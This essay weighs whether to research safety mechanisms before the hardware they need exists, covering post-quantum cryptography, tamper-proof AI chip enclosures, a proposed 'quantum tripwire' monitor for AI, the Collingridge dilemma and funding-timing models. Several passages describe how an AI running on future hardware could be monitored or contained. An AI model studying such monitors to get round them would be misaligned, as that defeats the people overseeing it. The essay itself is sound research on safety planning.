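# Whether to research safety mechanisms before the hardware they need exists

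## What it means to research a safety mechanism before its hardware exists

A safety mechanism is a device, protocol or design feature added to a technology to prevent or limit harm, such as a fuse or the encryption that protects a bank transfer. Both the mechanism and the system it protects depend on physical hardware, and engineers mostly design safeguards after that hardware exists. In a few fields, researchers have started sooner. They have proposed monitors for artificial intelligence (AI) running on quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and new tamper-proof units for AI chips. There are older cases in nanotechnology and missile defence. Whether to fund and staff such work in advance is a practical dispute. The same researchers could be working on hazards that already exist, but a safeguard that takes fifteen years to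 develop will be too late for a danger that arrives in ten.

A safety mechanism is speculative, as the term is used here, if its feasibility is unproven because the hardware it needs does not exist. Calling a mechanism speculative is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, distinguishes physical possibility, which covers everything the laws of nature do not forbid, from technical possibility, which covers what humans can build. Speculative mechanisms are physically possible but not yet shown to be technically possible. Researchers who show that no law of physics rules out a device still know very little about whether anyone could manufacture it, at what price, or by when.

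Lead time is the number of years between starting research on a mechanism and having it ready to use. It tends to be long even when the hardware already exists, because inventing the mechanism is only part of the work. In the NIST interview *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, the mathematician Andrew Regenscheid says the US standards institute spent more than a decade soliciting new encryption algorithms. Cryptographers around the world scrutinised the candidates for seven years, and the principal standards became final in 2024. Regenscheid expects software makers to adopt them over the next decade. That would make it roughly twenty years from the first call for algorithms to general use, even though the algorithms needed no new hardware.

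### What is missing: the threat, the defence or both

Proposals differ in which piece of hardware is absent, and the difference decides how much anyone can find out in advance.

Sometimes a defence can run on existing hardware before the threat it addresses exists. Post-quantum cryptography, a family of cryptographic methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, runs on the phones and servers people own now. According to NIST, today's quantum computers are much too small and unstable to break even the older methods. Researchers can build the defence, test it with attacks and fix the weaknesses they find, but they must rely on theory to estimate how strong a quantum attacker would be. Such a mechanism is not, strictly speaking, speculative, so its success is a limited precedent for proposals that depend on hardware nobody has built.

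In other cases the danger is present or near, but the defence does not exist yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could prove or enforce claims about how people use the chip. The designers can study existing chips and data centres, so they know fairly well what they have to attach the device to. They are uncertain whether anyone can make an enclosure that holds against a hostile state. Even here the boundary between existing and missing hardware is not sharp, because Petrie and colleagues want early versions to borrow security features from existing chips and rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras.

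The proposals most vulnerable to wrong guesses are those in which both the AI and the safety mechanism need unbuilt hardware. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) imagine a "quantum tripwire", a monitor inside a quantum computer running an AI, which would raise a flag if the AI did something forbidden. Its designer has to guess what the computer will be like, then what sort of AI will run on it, then what sort of monitor would work on both. A mistake about the computer undermines the other two guesses.

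### Four levels of commitment

People can take up an idea like this with very different degrees of seriousness. Naming it in a research agenda takes the least effort. *Provably safe systems* (2023) sets out a programme for AI whose safety would rest on mathematical proof. Its item on quantum formal verification is a single sentence that proposes developing a formalism to extend proofs of a program's correctness to quantum computing. Someone can think an idea belongs on such a list without believing it will work.

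Studying a mechanism on paper takes a researcher weeks, months or years. Sevilla and Moreno's article is a short example, which they describe as exploratory, and its result was mostly negative. They do not expect quantum computing to matter to current work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) goes into far more engineering detail, with separate sections on the added processor, the secure enclosure, the cryptographic hardware and ways to retrofit existing chips.

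Building a prototype involves engineers, suppliers and larger budgets. It is also the first stage at which tests, rather than arguments, can show that a design fails. Petrie and colleagues ask for funding at this level, starting with an open-source processor design and methods for detecting tampering on chips already in use.

Relying on a mechanism in policy means making a plan, treaty or deployment decision that goes wrong if the mechanism does not work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a blueprint for controlling the computing power behind advanced AI, comes close to this kind of reliance. But it calls flexHEGs conceptual, gives them a foundational role only "if realized", and recommends pursuing simpler licensing controls in parallel. A government that relaxed its other controls because flexHEGs were on the way would be relying on a promised safeguard that does not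 yet work, and so risking false reassurance.

Many disputes about speculative safety work come from people arguing about different levels of commitment. In *If and Then*, Nordmann objects to sentences that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a duty to respond to it now, dropping the "if" along the way. This objection is strong against relying on speculative work in policy, or against a large research programme. It hardly applies to one line in a research agenda, or to a short article that keeps its conditionals and tells most readers that the subject can wait.

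The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, invites the same confusion, because a quick reader could take it as a verdict against all early work. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. It would be a mistake to apply that guess to a three-month feasibility study, because Ord's leading example is a researcher who spends a decade on one approach to one risk. The essay also allows for some early specialist research to find out whether a risk is credible. People make the opposite mistake when they defend a request for prototype money by pointing out that thinking costs little.

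### How early work can fail

Early work on a mechanism can prove useless for at least five reasons. The hardware may never arrive, or may arrive too late to matter. Sevilla and Moreno leave open whether reliable quantum computers will exist before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If they don't, there will be no quantum AI for a tripwire to monitor when people most want a tripwire.

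The hardware may also arrive in a different form from the one researchers expected. Sevilla and Moreno also ask whether an advanced AI would be entirely a quantum agent or an ordinary program that sends certain calculations to a quantum processor. In the second case, an overseer could read the inputs and outputs of those calculations, and a monitor designed for an entirely quantum agent would fit the system badly.

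The mechanism itself may prove infeasible. Sevilla and Moreno considered detecting whether a quantum AI had interacted with the outside world by checking whether its quantum state had partly collapsed, since such interaction forces a collapse. They found that a state can look collapsed merely because all its branches happen to agree, and that checking the state collapses it anyway. The remaining ways of measuring the state are inefficient. Ruling the idea out took them only a few paragraphs.

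A feasible mechanism can still be ready too late. Petrie and colleagues say that strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols could take several years to develop, and they concede that AI risks may be too urgent for that schedule. Even a device that is ready in time still has to be adopted. They also say that a comprehensive agreement built on flexHEGs is very unlikely unless major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. If those states trusted one another enough, simpler methods such as inspections might make the device unnecessary.

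Ord points to another kind of loss. Even when the mechanism succeeds, the early researcher's time may have achieved little, because other people would have done the work anyway or could have done it more easily with later tools.

These hazards compound. Suppose a proposal has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each of the five failures, given that it has avoided the ones before. Its chance of avoiding all five is about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 59 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they show how a proposal can look reasonable at every step and still be unlikely to succeed. Such a proposal may still be worth backing if the harm is large and the study is cheap. The odds also depend on which hardware is missing. Post-quantum cryptography avoids some of these failures because it runs on computers that are already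 in every office, while a quantum tripwire faces all five.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Arguments about timing in technology policy often return to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma is that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Nordmann, 2010, *A forensics of wishing*), but by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

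Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the structure of Collingridge's dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects are coming and be able to alter the technology. In the early years they don't know, which is the "prediction horn" of the dilemma. By the time they do, other technologies have grown up around the original one, and they lack the power to change it because they would have to change many of the others too. This is the "control horn". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have altered its design, but they could not have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are now obvious, but the design is hard to change.

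Each side of the argument over early safety research can cite half of the dilemma. Those who want to start now can cite the control horn, because adding a safeguard will be slow and expensive once the world's data centres are full of chips without one. The prediction horn supports waiting, since any safeguard designed today is based on a guess. Both problems are part of the dilemma, so it can't settle which side is right. The dilemma also applies to the safeguard, which is itself a technology. If standards bodies fix its design early, a design that later proves wrong may be hard to change.

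Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. This includes keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs and moving in small steps. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. Collingridge also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Some safety hardware would have several of these features. By his reasoning, that counts against an early, expensive commitment to any single safeguard, but not against studying it early.

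Croy doubts that the remedy works without some ability to predict. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and at the start nobody knows how much to spend on it. A planner in 1908 could not have foreseen air pollution from cars or estimated what monitoring it would cost. Croy argues that someone completely ignorant of the future has no reason to prefer the correctable path and may as well choose at random. This seems right, but complete ignorance is rare. Croy notes that forecasters could say much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908, and recommends that people who know only a little develop a varied set of options and make sure that some are easy to correct.

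The dilemma is stronger in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that experience has refuted the extreme claim that control is impossible. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, and when competent organisations can build caution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. They have had more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm and with loosely defined technologies, which the article says include AI and nanotechnology. By that measure, the designers of post-quantum codes had an easier task than anyone designing a monitor for a future AI, because they knew what kind of attack they had to stop.

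Other critics question the dilemma's premises. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and question them for present-day research. Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a problem that can be solved. On this view, looking for the right moment to intervene wrongly assumes that people can design the future in advance, when they can only try things, watch the effects and adjust. A reader who accepts this would not take Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to hurry.

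Views on when to begin fall roughly into three camps. The first would start early, arguing that lead times are so long, and so many steps must happen in sequence, that research begun once the hardware appears will finish after the harm has occurred. The second would wait, arguing that nobody can predict the design of a distant machine well enough to protect it, so most early work won't suit the actual machine and will draw attention from existing dangers. The third would fund small studies in stages, continuing only if the last one gave a reason to.

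## The case for starting early

Advocates of starting early argue that adding a safeguard may require only a change to a drawing before manufacturers settle on a design, but can mean replacing equipment all over the world afterwards. This is the half of the Collingridge dilemma that supports their case. Safeguards also take years to develop. If a mechanism takes fifteen years and its inventors wait for the hardware, people will live with the danger for fifteen years before they get any protection. Extra money can only partly shorten the delay, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished. Early results also shape later work, and a field heading in the wrong direction is easier to redirect in its second year than in its twentieth. Finally, nobody knows when the safeguard will be needed. It could be much sooner than most people expect, in which case only work already under way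 would help.

This is a good argument for doing something early, but it doesn't establish what to do. The most careful versions come from writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster), who favor some kinds of early work over others. Designing a particular device for a machine nobody has built looks like a poor use of early effort in Ord's 2014 essay and a somewhat better one in the models that followed it.

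### Which kinds of work to do first

Ord begins with a reason to delay that he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. In his example, a researcher who has spent ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that policy work would have achieved more. Ord does not blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she exposed herself to bad luck more than she had to. Other things being equal, an hour of work against a risk is therefore worth more the later it is done.

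Some work gains enough from an early start to outweigh the reasons to wait. Course setting changes the direction of later work. If a community is training specialists in the wrong subject, noticing in the first year prevents more wasted training than noticing in the tenth. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree or a lower risk that the organisation will collapse. Growth uses labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and recruitment can do far better while willing recruits are easy to find. Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or break up.

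Ord guesses that early specific research may be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. He also thinks it quite plausible that labour spent now on growth or on finding a better direction produces ten times as much value, though he does not state the baseline for this second figure. If both figures share a baseline, an hour of good course setting in 2014 was worth about a hundred hours of specific research that year. He gives no calculation for either figure, so both are informed guesses about orders of magnitude.

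Early technical research still belongs in this scheme mainly because of its side effects. It can show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention, which counts as course setting, and it can give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, which counts as growth. It also gives fundraisers and recruits something concrete, and Ord doubts that a movement could survive for long on abstractions. A reader who commented on the essay in 2014 went further, arguing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research, and that hands-on work teaches things that theorising will not. That seems right, and it also blurs Ord's categories, because often people can only learn that a direction is wrong by pursuing it for a while.

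By this standard, Sevilla and Moreno's article was course setting, because it was likely to change what people did next. It told most alignment researchers that they did not need to work on quantum computing. A full engineering design for a quantum tripwire would be the kind of research Ord discounts, because it would not be likely to have that effect, even if it cited the same physics.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce each other's nuclear bombers and needed proof that the aircraft were gone. The solution was to saw the bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time, and complains that many who dismiss verification of an AI treaty have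 thought about it for less than a day. The story supports cheap early study, but it gives less support for inventing new devices, since the solution used an existing tool.

### Steps that must happen in order

The last consideration in Ord's essay, serial depth, bears most directly on speculative mechanisms. It is the number of research steps that must be done one after another, however many people help. If a safeguard depends on a long series of new ideas, each building on the one before, hiring a thousand researchers in the final year will not produce it. NIST's work on encryption also had to proceed in order. Cryptographers could not begin their seven years of scrutiny until somebody had submitted algorithms, and software makers could not adopt the standards until NIST had published them.

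Ord is least certain of this factor. The business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, and he cannot say how the gain compares with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

The gain also depends on which step first needs the missing hardware. Suppose a mechanism takes ten steps of eighteen months each, and researchers can do the first six on paper or on existing machines. If they start nine years before the hardware arrives, they will finish six years after it arrives instead of fifteen. If the second step requires measurements on the real device, however, an early start saves only eighteen months, whether the researchers begin two years ahead or twenty. Researchers designed post-quantum codes without needing a quantum computer, but they would need one almost immediately to design a quantum tripwire. Serial depth is therefore a strong reason to start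 early if many steps come before the first one that needs the hardware, and a weak reason otherwise.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Ord's essay treats the danger as far off and gives little weight to the chance that it comes early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepts most of Ord's picture but adds uncertainty about when the danger will arrive. Only people working now can do anything about a risk that arrives in ten years, while many others will have the chance to work on one that arrives in fifty. A simpler reason to prefer early results is that an unforeseen event may wreck a long-term plan before it produces any.

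The model assumes that we know only roughly how much work a safeguard will take, for example between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold band of that range equally likely. Raising the total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds 25 points, but takes a hundred times as much additional work. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so adding one researcher-year to a total of r raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/r.

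Cotton-Barratt applies this to two versions of the AI safety problem. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years of 2015. In L it arrives later, between 20 and 70 years on. For either problem X, p(X) is the probability of facing it, n(X) is how relevant today's work will prove once nearsightedness has taken its toll, and r(X) is all the work people will have done by the deadline. The value v(X) of one extra unit of work is then proportional to p(X) × n(X) / r(X), and the comparison between the two problems is:

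v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The probabilities favour the later problem, since almost everyone in 2015 thought AI was more likely to come later than soon. The other two ratios tend to favour the early problem, because people can see it more clearly and will have had less time to work on it.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, guessed each ratio. The median guesses were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Their product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as a unit on the later one, even though the early problem was less than a quarter as likely.

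This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt doubts that, so he also built a model with the opposite assumption, in which each field grows in proportion to the work already in it. Work that enlarges a field by 1 per cent today then still leaves it 1 per cent larger at the deadline, whenever that is. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent adds the same amount to the chance of success for either problem, so the value of extra work depends only on how likely the problem is and how small its field is now. The median guess was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying the ratio of their likelihoods, 0.22, by 3 gives 0.66 for the value of work on the early problem relative to the later one. On these figures, work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on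 the early one.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between these results. He concludes that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and leans weakly towards more work on early arrival. The estimates may not support even that. The guesses for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the direct calculation gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every ratio and 153 with the highest. He warns that people with different estimates could reach opposite conclusions, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

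The model gives extra weight to work that would help if the danger came early. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, its author suggested some examples, including the design of containment mechanisms for AI, and said they could all turn out to be useless and still be worth trying. The argument fits containment software for ordinary computers well, but it fits a safeguard that needs a large quantum computer only if that computer might also come early. If advanced AI arrives first, the safeguard won't be available in the scenario that made early work look valuable.

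### Taking the easy problems first

Another commenter on Ord's essay gave a simpler reason to hurry, which is that someone who starts now in a growing field will do a larger fraction of the total work. Someone replied on the forum that this advantage is an illusion because early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to everyone who follows. Later researchers' losses therefore cancel the early researchers' gains, according to the reply.

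The reply is correct if the deadline is fixed, other people will do the same amount of work regardless, and the order of the work doesn't matter. If the field will put in 1,000 researcher-years by the deadline, one more makes 1,001 whether it comes first or last. Starting early may let a researcher solve more problems personally, but it doesn't bring the safeguard any closer to completion.

Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive can make early work more valuable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it arrives when the field has done only 100 researcher-years of work, and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives after 1,000. A researcher-year done now counts in both cases, so its value is 0.2/100 + 0.8/1,000, or 0.0028 in arbitrary units. A researcher-year done late counts only in the second case and is worth 0.0008. Early work is therefore three and a half times as valuable before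 any allowance for nearsightedness. If Ord's tenfold discount applies only where the danger comes late, early work is still about 2.6 times as valuable. If it applies in both cases, late work is nearly 3 times as valuable. The figures are invented, but they show that Ord and Cotton-Barratt differ over how well anyone today can direct research at a danger that arrives soon.

The reply also fails where early work draws in more people. Its author granted this and thought early work might have that effect in cultured meat, but doubted that it did in AI safety. The reply fails too where others cannot start until somebody has taken the first step, which is another case of serial depth.

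### How fast to spend

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a more elaborate model in October 2022, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk by effective altruists, who try to do the most good with charitable resources. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. Influence has a half-life of under three years, and research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year as AI systems change.

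Research and influence together make up preparedness. The chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all. For each year t, the model takes the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then and multiplies it by the chance of success Q(t). It discounts the product at a rate d, set at 2 per cent a year, for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Adding up all the years gives the quantity the funder wants to maximise:

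U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

A program then searches for the spending schedule that maximises U. The best schedules spend an average of 5 to 35 per cent of the money a year from 2022 to 2030, depending on when AGI is likely to come and how hard it is to make safe. Cook and Corlouer put the actual rate at 3 per cent or less.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
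|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% a year | about 30% a year | about 35% a year |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5 to 6.5% |

An earlier AGI date always calls for faster spending, but the effect of difficulty depends on the date. If AGI is likely by 2030, a harder problem is a reason to spend faster, but if it is likely to come in 2050, a harder problem is a reason to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. The best schedule does 39 per cent better than spending a steady 4 per cent a year with a 2030 date and medium difficulty, but only about 1.6 per cent better with a 2050 date and a hard problem. Designers of distant safeguards usually have something like the 2050 case in mind, so the model gives them little reason to hurry.

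The model has a setting for serial research, but it does not settle the question Ord left open. Ord was concerned with steps that take time however much anyone spends. Cook and Corlouer call research "serial" when progress gets more expensive as it comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They found that the funder should spend faster if research is highly serial or highly parallel than if it is neither. The serial result surprised them, and they left it for later work.

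Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is that it handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most when AGI is far off. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". One input was out of date within weeks, because more than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as the movement's wealth was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. In their sensitivity tests, slower growth in funds lowers the best spending rate but leaves it above the actual one, so their advice to spend faster may well still have held after the collapse. But that advice covered a whole budget, about half of which went to influence rather than research.

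### What happened to the forecasts

Ord's advice in 2014 relied on a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. The leading researchers among them gave 2050. Based on these dates, Ord allowed 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would occur.

By late 2026, some forecasters thought that estimate was far too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. If they are right, the safety researchers of 2014 had about thirteen years, roughly half of Ord's lower figure.

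The recent record gives some reason to take forecasts of rapid AI progress seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found nearly all of them too slow. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But he notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far, and those effects are closer than mathematical results to the changes that would make a safeguard urgent.

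Ord's forecast has changed much less. His March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he describes loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He gave Wiblin the same median in July. It is only two years earlier than the survey figure he used in 2014, so on his present view the old estimate had about the right midpoint but far too narrow a range. He now argues that planners should stop choosing between short and long forecasts and prepare for the whole range, because the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the events are about to happen.

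Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also changed quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes making a video about why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. Anyone who had planned a ten-year research programme around the prevailing forecast would have had to replan it twice.

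The newer dates strengthen Cotton-Barratt's argument. The median guess of 0.22 in 2015 implied an 18 per cent chance that AI would arrive by 2035, given that it arrived within 70 years. Even his growth model, the less favourable of the two, favours work on the early-arrival scenario once that chance passes 25 per cent. Lifland and colleagues' estimates are far above that threshold. Ord's very probably are too, since he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance within five years and an even chance by 2038. Looking back, people concerned about AI in the mid-2010s had more reason to work directly on the early-arrival scenario than Ord's essay suggested.

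The essay holds up better on whether they could have aimed that work well. Ord points out that nine years before 2026 there were no large language models, nor any transformers, the type of neural network behind them. A safeguard designed in 2014 around the details of the AI of the day would have been built for the wrong kind of system. Researchers also had good luck that nobody had planned for, because today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which researchers can read for signs of trouble. Ord told Wiblin that earlier thinkers would have found this miraculous.

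There is also some evidence for Ord's advice about growth. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose this example himself, and fields that never grew are harder to remember.

An early deadline for transformative AI gives someone deciding in 2026 whether to begin a long project a reason to start now, but also a reason to fear finishing too late. Ord responds by estimating the loss. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have an effect, so a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first leaves it with 80 per cent of its value. In the conversation with Wiblin, he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but still thought it worth doing if, without that loss, it would achieve ten times as much as the alternatives. He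 also accepts that direct safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing late.

The estimate is much lower for a mechanism that needs new hardware. On Ord's forecast, a quantum tripwire finished in 2038 would have a 50 per cent chance of being ready before transformative AI. It would then need the right kind of quantum computer to exist and an AI to be running on it. If each of those conditions had a 30 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, less than 5 per cent of the original value would remain. On the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, almost none would remain.

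## The case for waiting until the hardware takes shape

People who favor waiting can accept that a future machine could be dangerous, but they think safety work will go better once engineers have settled on a kind of hardware. A safety researcher can then measure it, attack it and ask its makers for changes. Before that, she has to invent a design for the machine as well as the safeguard. In the meantime, she has plenty of work to do on existing chips and AI models.

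Nordmann gave this view its best-known philosophical defence in 2007. He was writing about ethicists who debated immortality, mind-reading devices and other hoped-for products of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In remarks reported in a blog post, *Against nanoethics*, he complained that it asked too much of him as a citizen to believe in, and even prepare for, everything that does not plainly break the laws of nature. Designers of safeguards can easily argue as those ethicists did when they ask for resources to prepare for a technology nobody has built, though Nordmann was not criticizing them.

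### How the "if" drops out

Nordmann's sharpest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer it and become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. He objects to a shorter version, in which anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is already complicit in murder. This version treats a remote possibility as close to a fact, and turns a question for some future society into an accusation against people living now. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". The closest he comes to naming someone who argued this way is the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. The example therefore illustrates the mistake better than it shows how common it was.

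A case for a quantum tripwire could go wrong in the same way. It might start from two premises: if a dangerous AI ever ran on a quantum computer, its overseers would need a way to monitor it, and designing such a monitor would take many years. The first is true and the second probably is. But to conclude that work must start now, the case needs a further premise, that such an AI is likely enough and near enough to justify the work, and nobody has supplied it.

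Nordmann found writers filling this gap with substitutes for evidence. Some treated the existence of a prediction as support for it. A 2006 *Guardian* article argued that a future of routine brain implants was anything but far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios in circulation. Others extrapolated from past progress. The minutes of one workshop reported that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that choosing letters by concentrating differs from transmitting a thought, so no existing trend led from one to the other.

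He also accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that failing to rule something out is not reason enough to take it seriously. He was right about that, but it now seems he was wrong to dismiss human-level AI. In 2007 he wrote that the prospect "remains incredible", whereas Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, only months from now.

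Nordmann accepts some preparation. His model is the response to global warming, in which people first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarks that nobody asked ethicists to work out the morals of life under water. He also suggests judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether research based on it is already funded. These two standards can give different results. Few people would now say that NIST should have waited to develop its new encryption, yet it fails the global-warming standard because the quantum computer it guards against would be a new capability. It passes the funding test, since *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) reports that at least 32 countries had a national quantum initiative or strategy by August 2023.

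### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, counts her among the defenders of looking ahead. She argues that effort should go wherever it best promotes what is valuable, and that calling a topic speculative does not settle where that is. Refusing to discuss speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work ethicists do. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the harm would be severe enough.

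That last point is strong, but it depends on a probability. Suppose a team could spend a year on a present hazard and save 10 lives. It could instead spend the year on a future hazard that would kill a billion people, and lower the chance of those deaths by 1 in 10,000 if the hazard arises. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will, the future work saves 1,000 lives on average. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves one. With these invented figures, the team's choice depends on whether the hazard's probability is above or below 1 in 10,000, and nobody can tell which it is when the hardware hasn't been designed.

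Nordmann's warning still applies here, because when a case rests on a number that no one can measure, a rising curve or a confident tone can easily take the number's place. Roache is right that banning speculation would be a poor remedy. The part of Nordmann's critique that still stands is that people should keep the "if" in their conclusions and offer evidence for it in proportion to what they are asking for. Nordmann later moved some way towards this view. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) grant that speculation is part of how ethics works, and ask for "reality checks" on technological promises before ethicists build on them.

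De Jong turns the compromise into a rule of thumb, using NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity. At levels 1 to 3, when nobody knows whether the technology will work, ethicists should examine the promises made about it and who is making them. Detailed study of consequences becomes useful with prototypes, at levels 4 to 6, and essential after that. Catastrophic stakes can justify starting sooner if there are signs that the technology is feasible. De Jong puts quantum computing at levels 1 to 3 but allows the exception for its threat to encryption. The case for extending the exception to a tripwire is weaker, because the AI it would monitor is a further invention that depends on quantum computing.

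Other defenders value speculation for the questions it raises. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* treats it as groundwork that identifies research questions and clarifies concepts before a technology is imminent. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* credits it with prompting questions that might otherwise go unasked. This defence suits philosophy better than engineering, because a clearer idea of consent will apply to whatever device arrives, while a circuit diagram may not. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* makes a similar distinction within ethics. It accepts extreme examples in basic moral philosophy if the principles are meant to hold even in extreme circumstances, but finds them harder to justify in applied work.

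### Looking as far as the horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead, but not too far. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he concedes that predictions about technology have a poor record. Writers expected the internet to trap people in echo chambers, targeted advertising to control them, and AI-written text to destroy democratic institutions. The actual effects were milder or more complicated. He thinks such forecasters reason directly from a technology's internal properties to its effects on society, and leave out the institutions and users in between.

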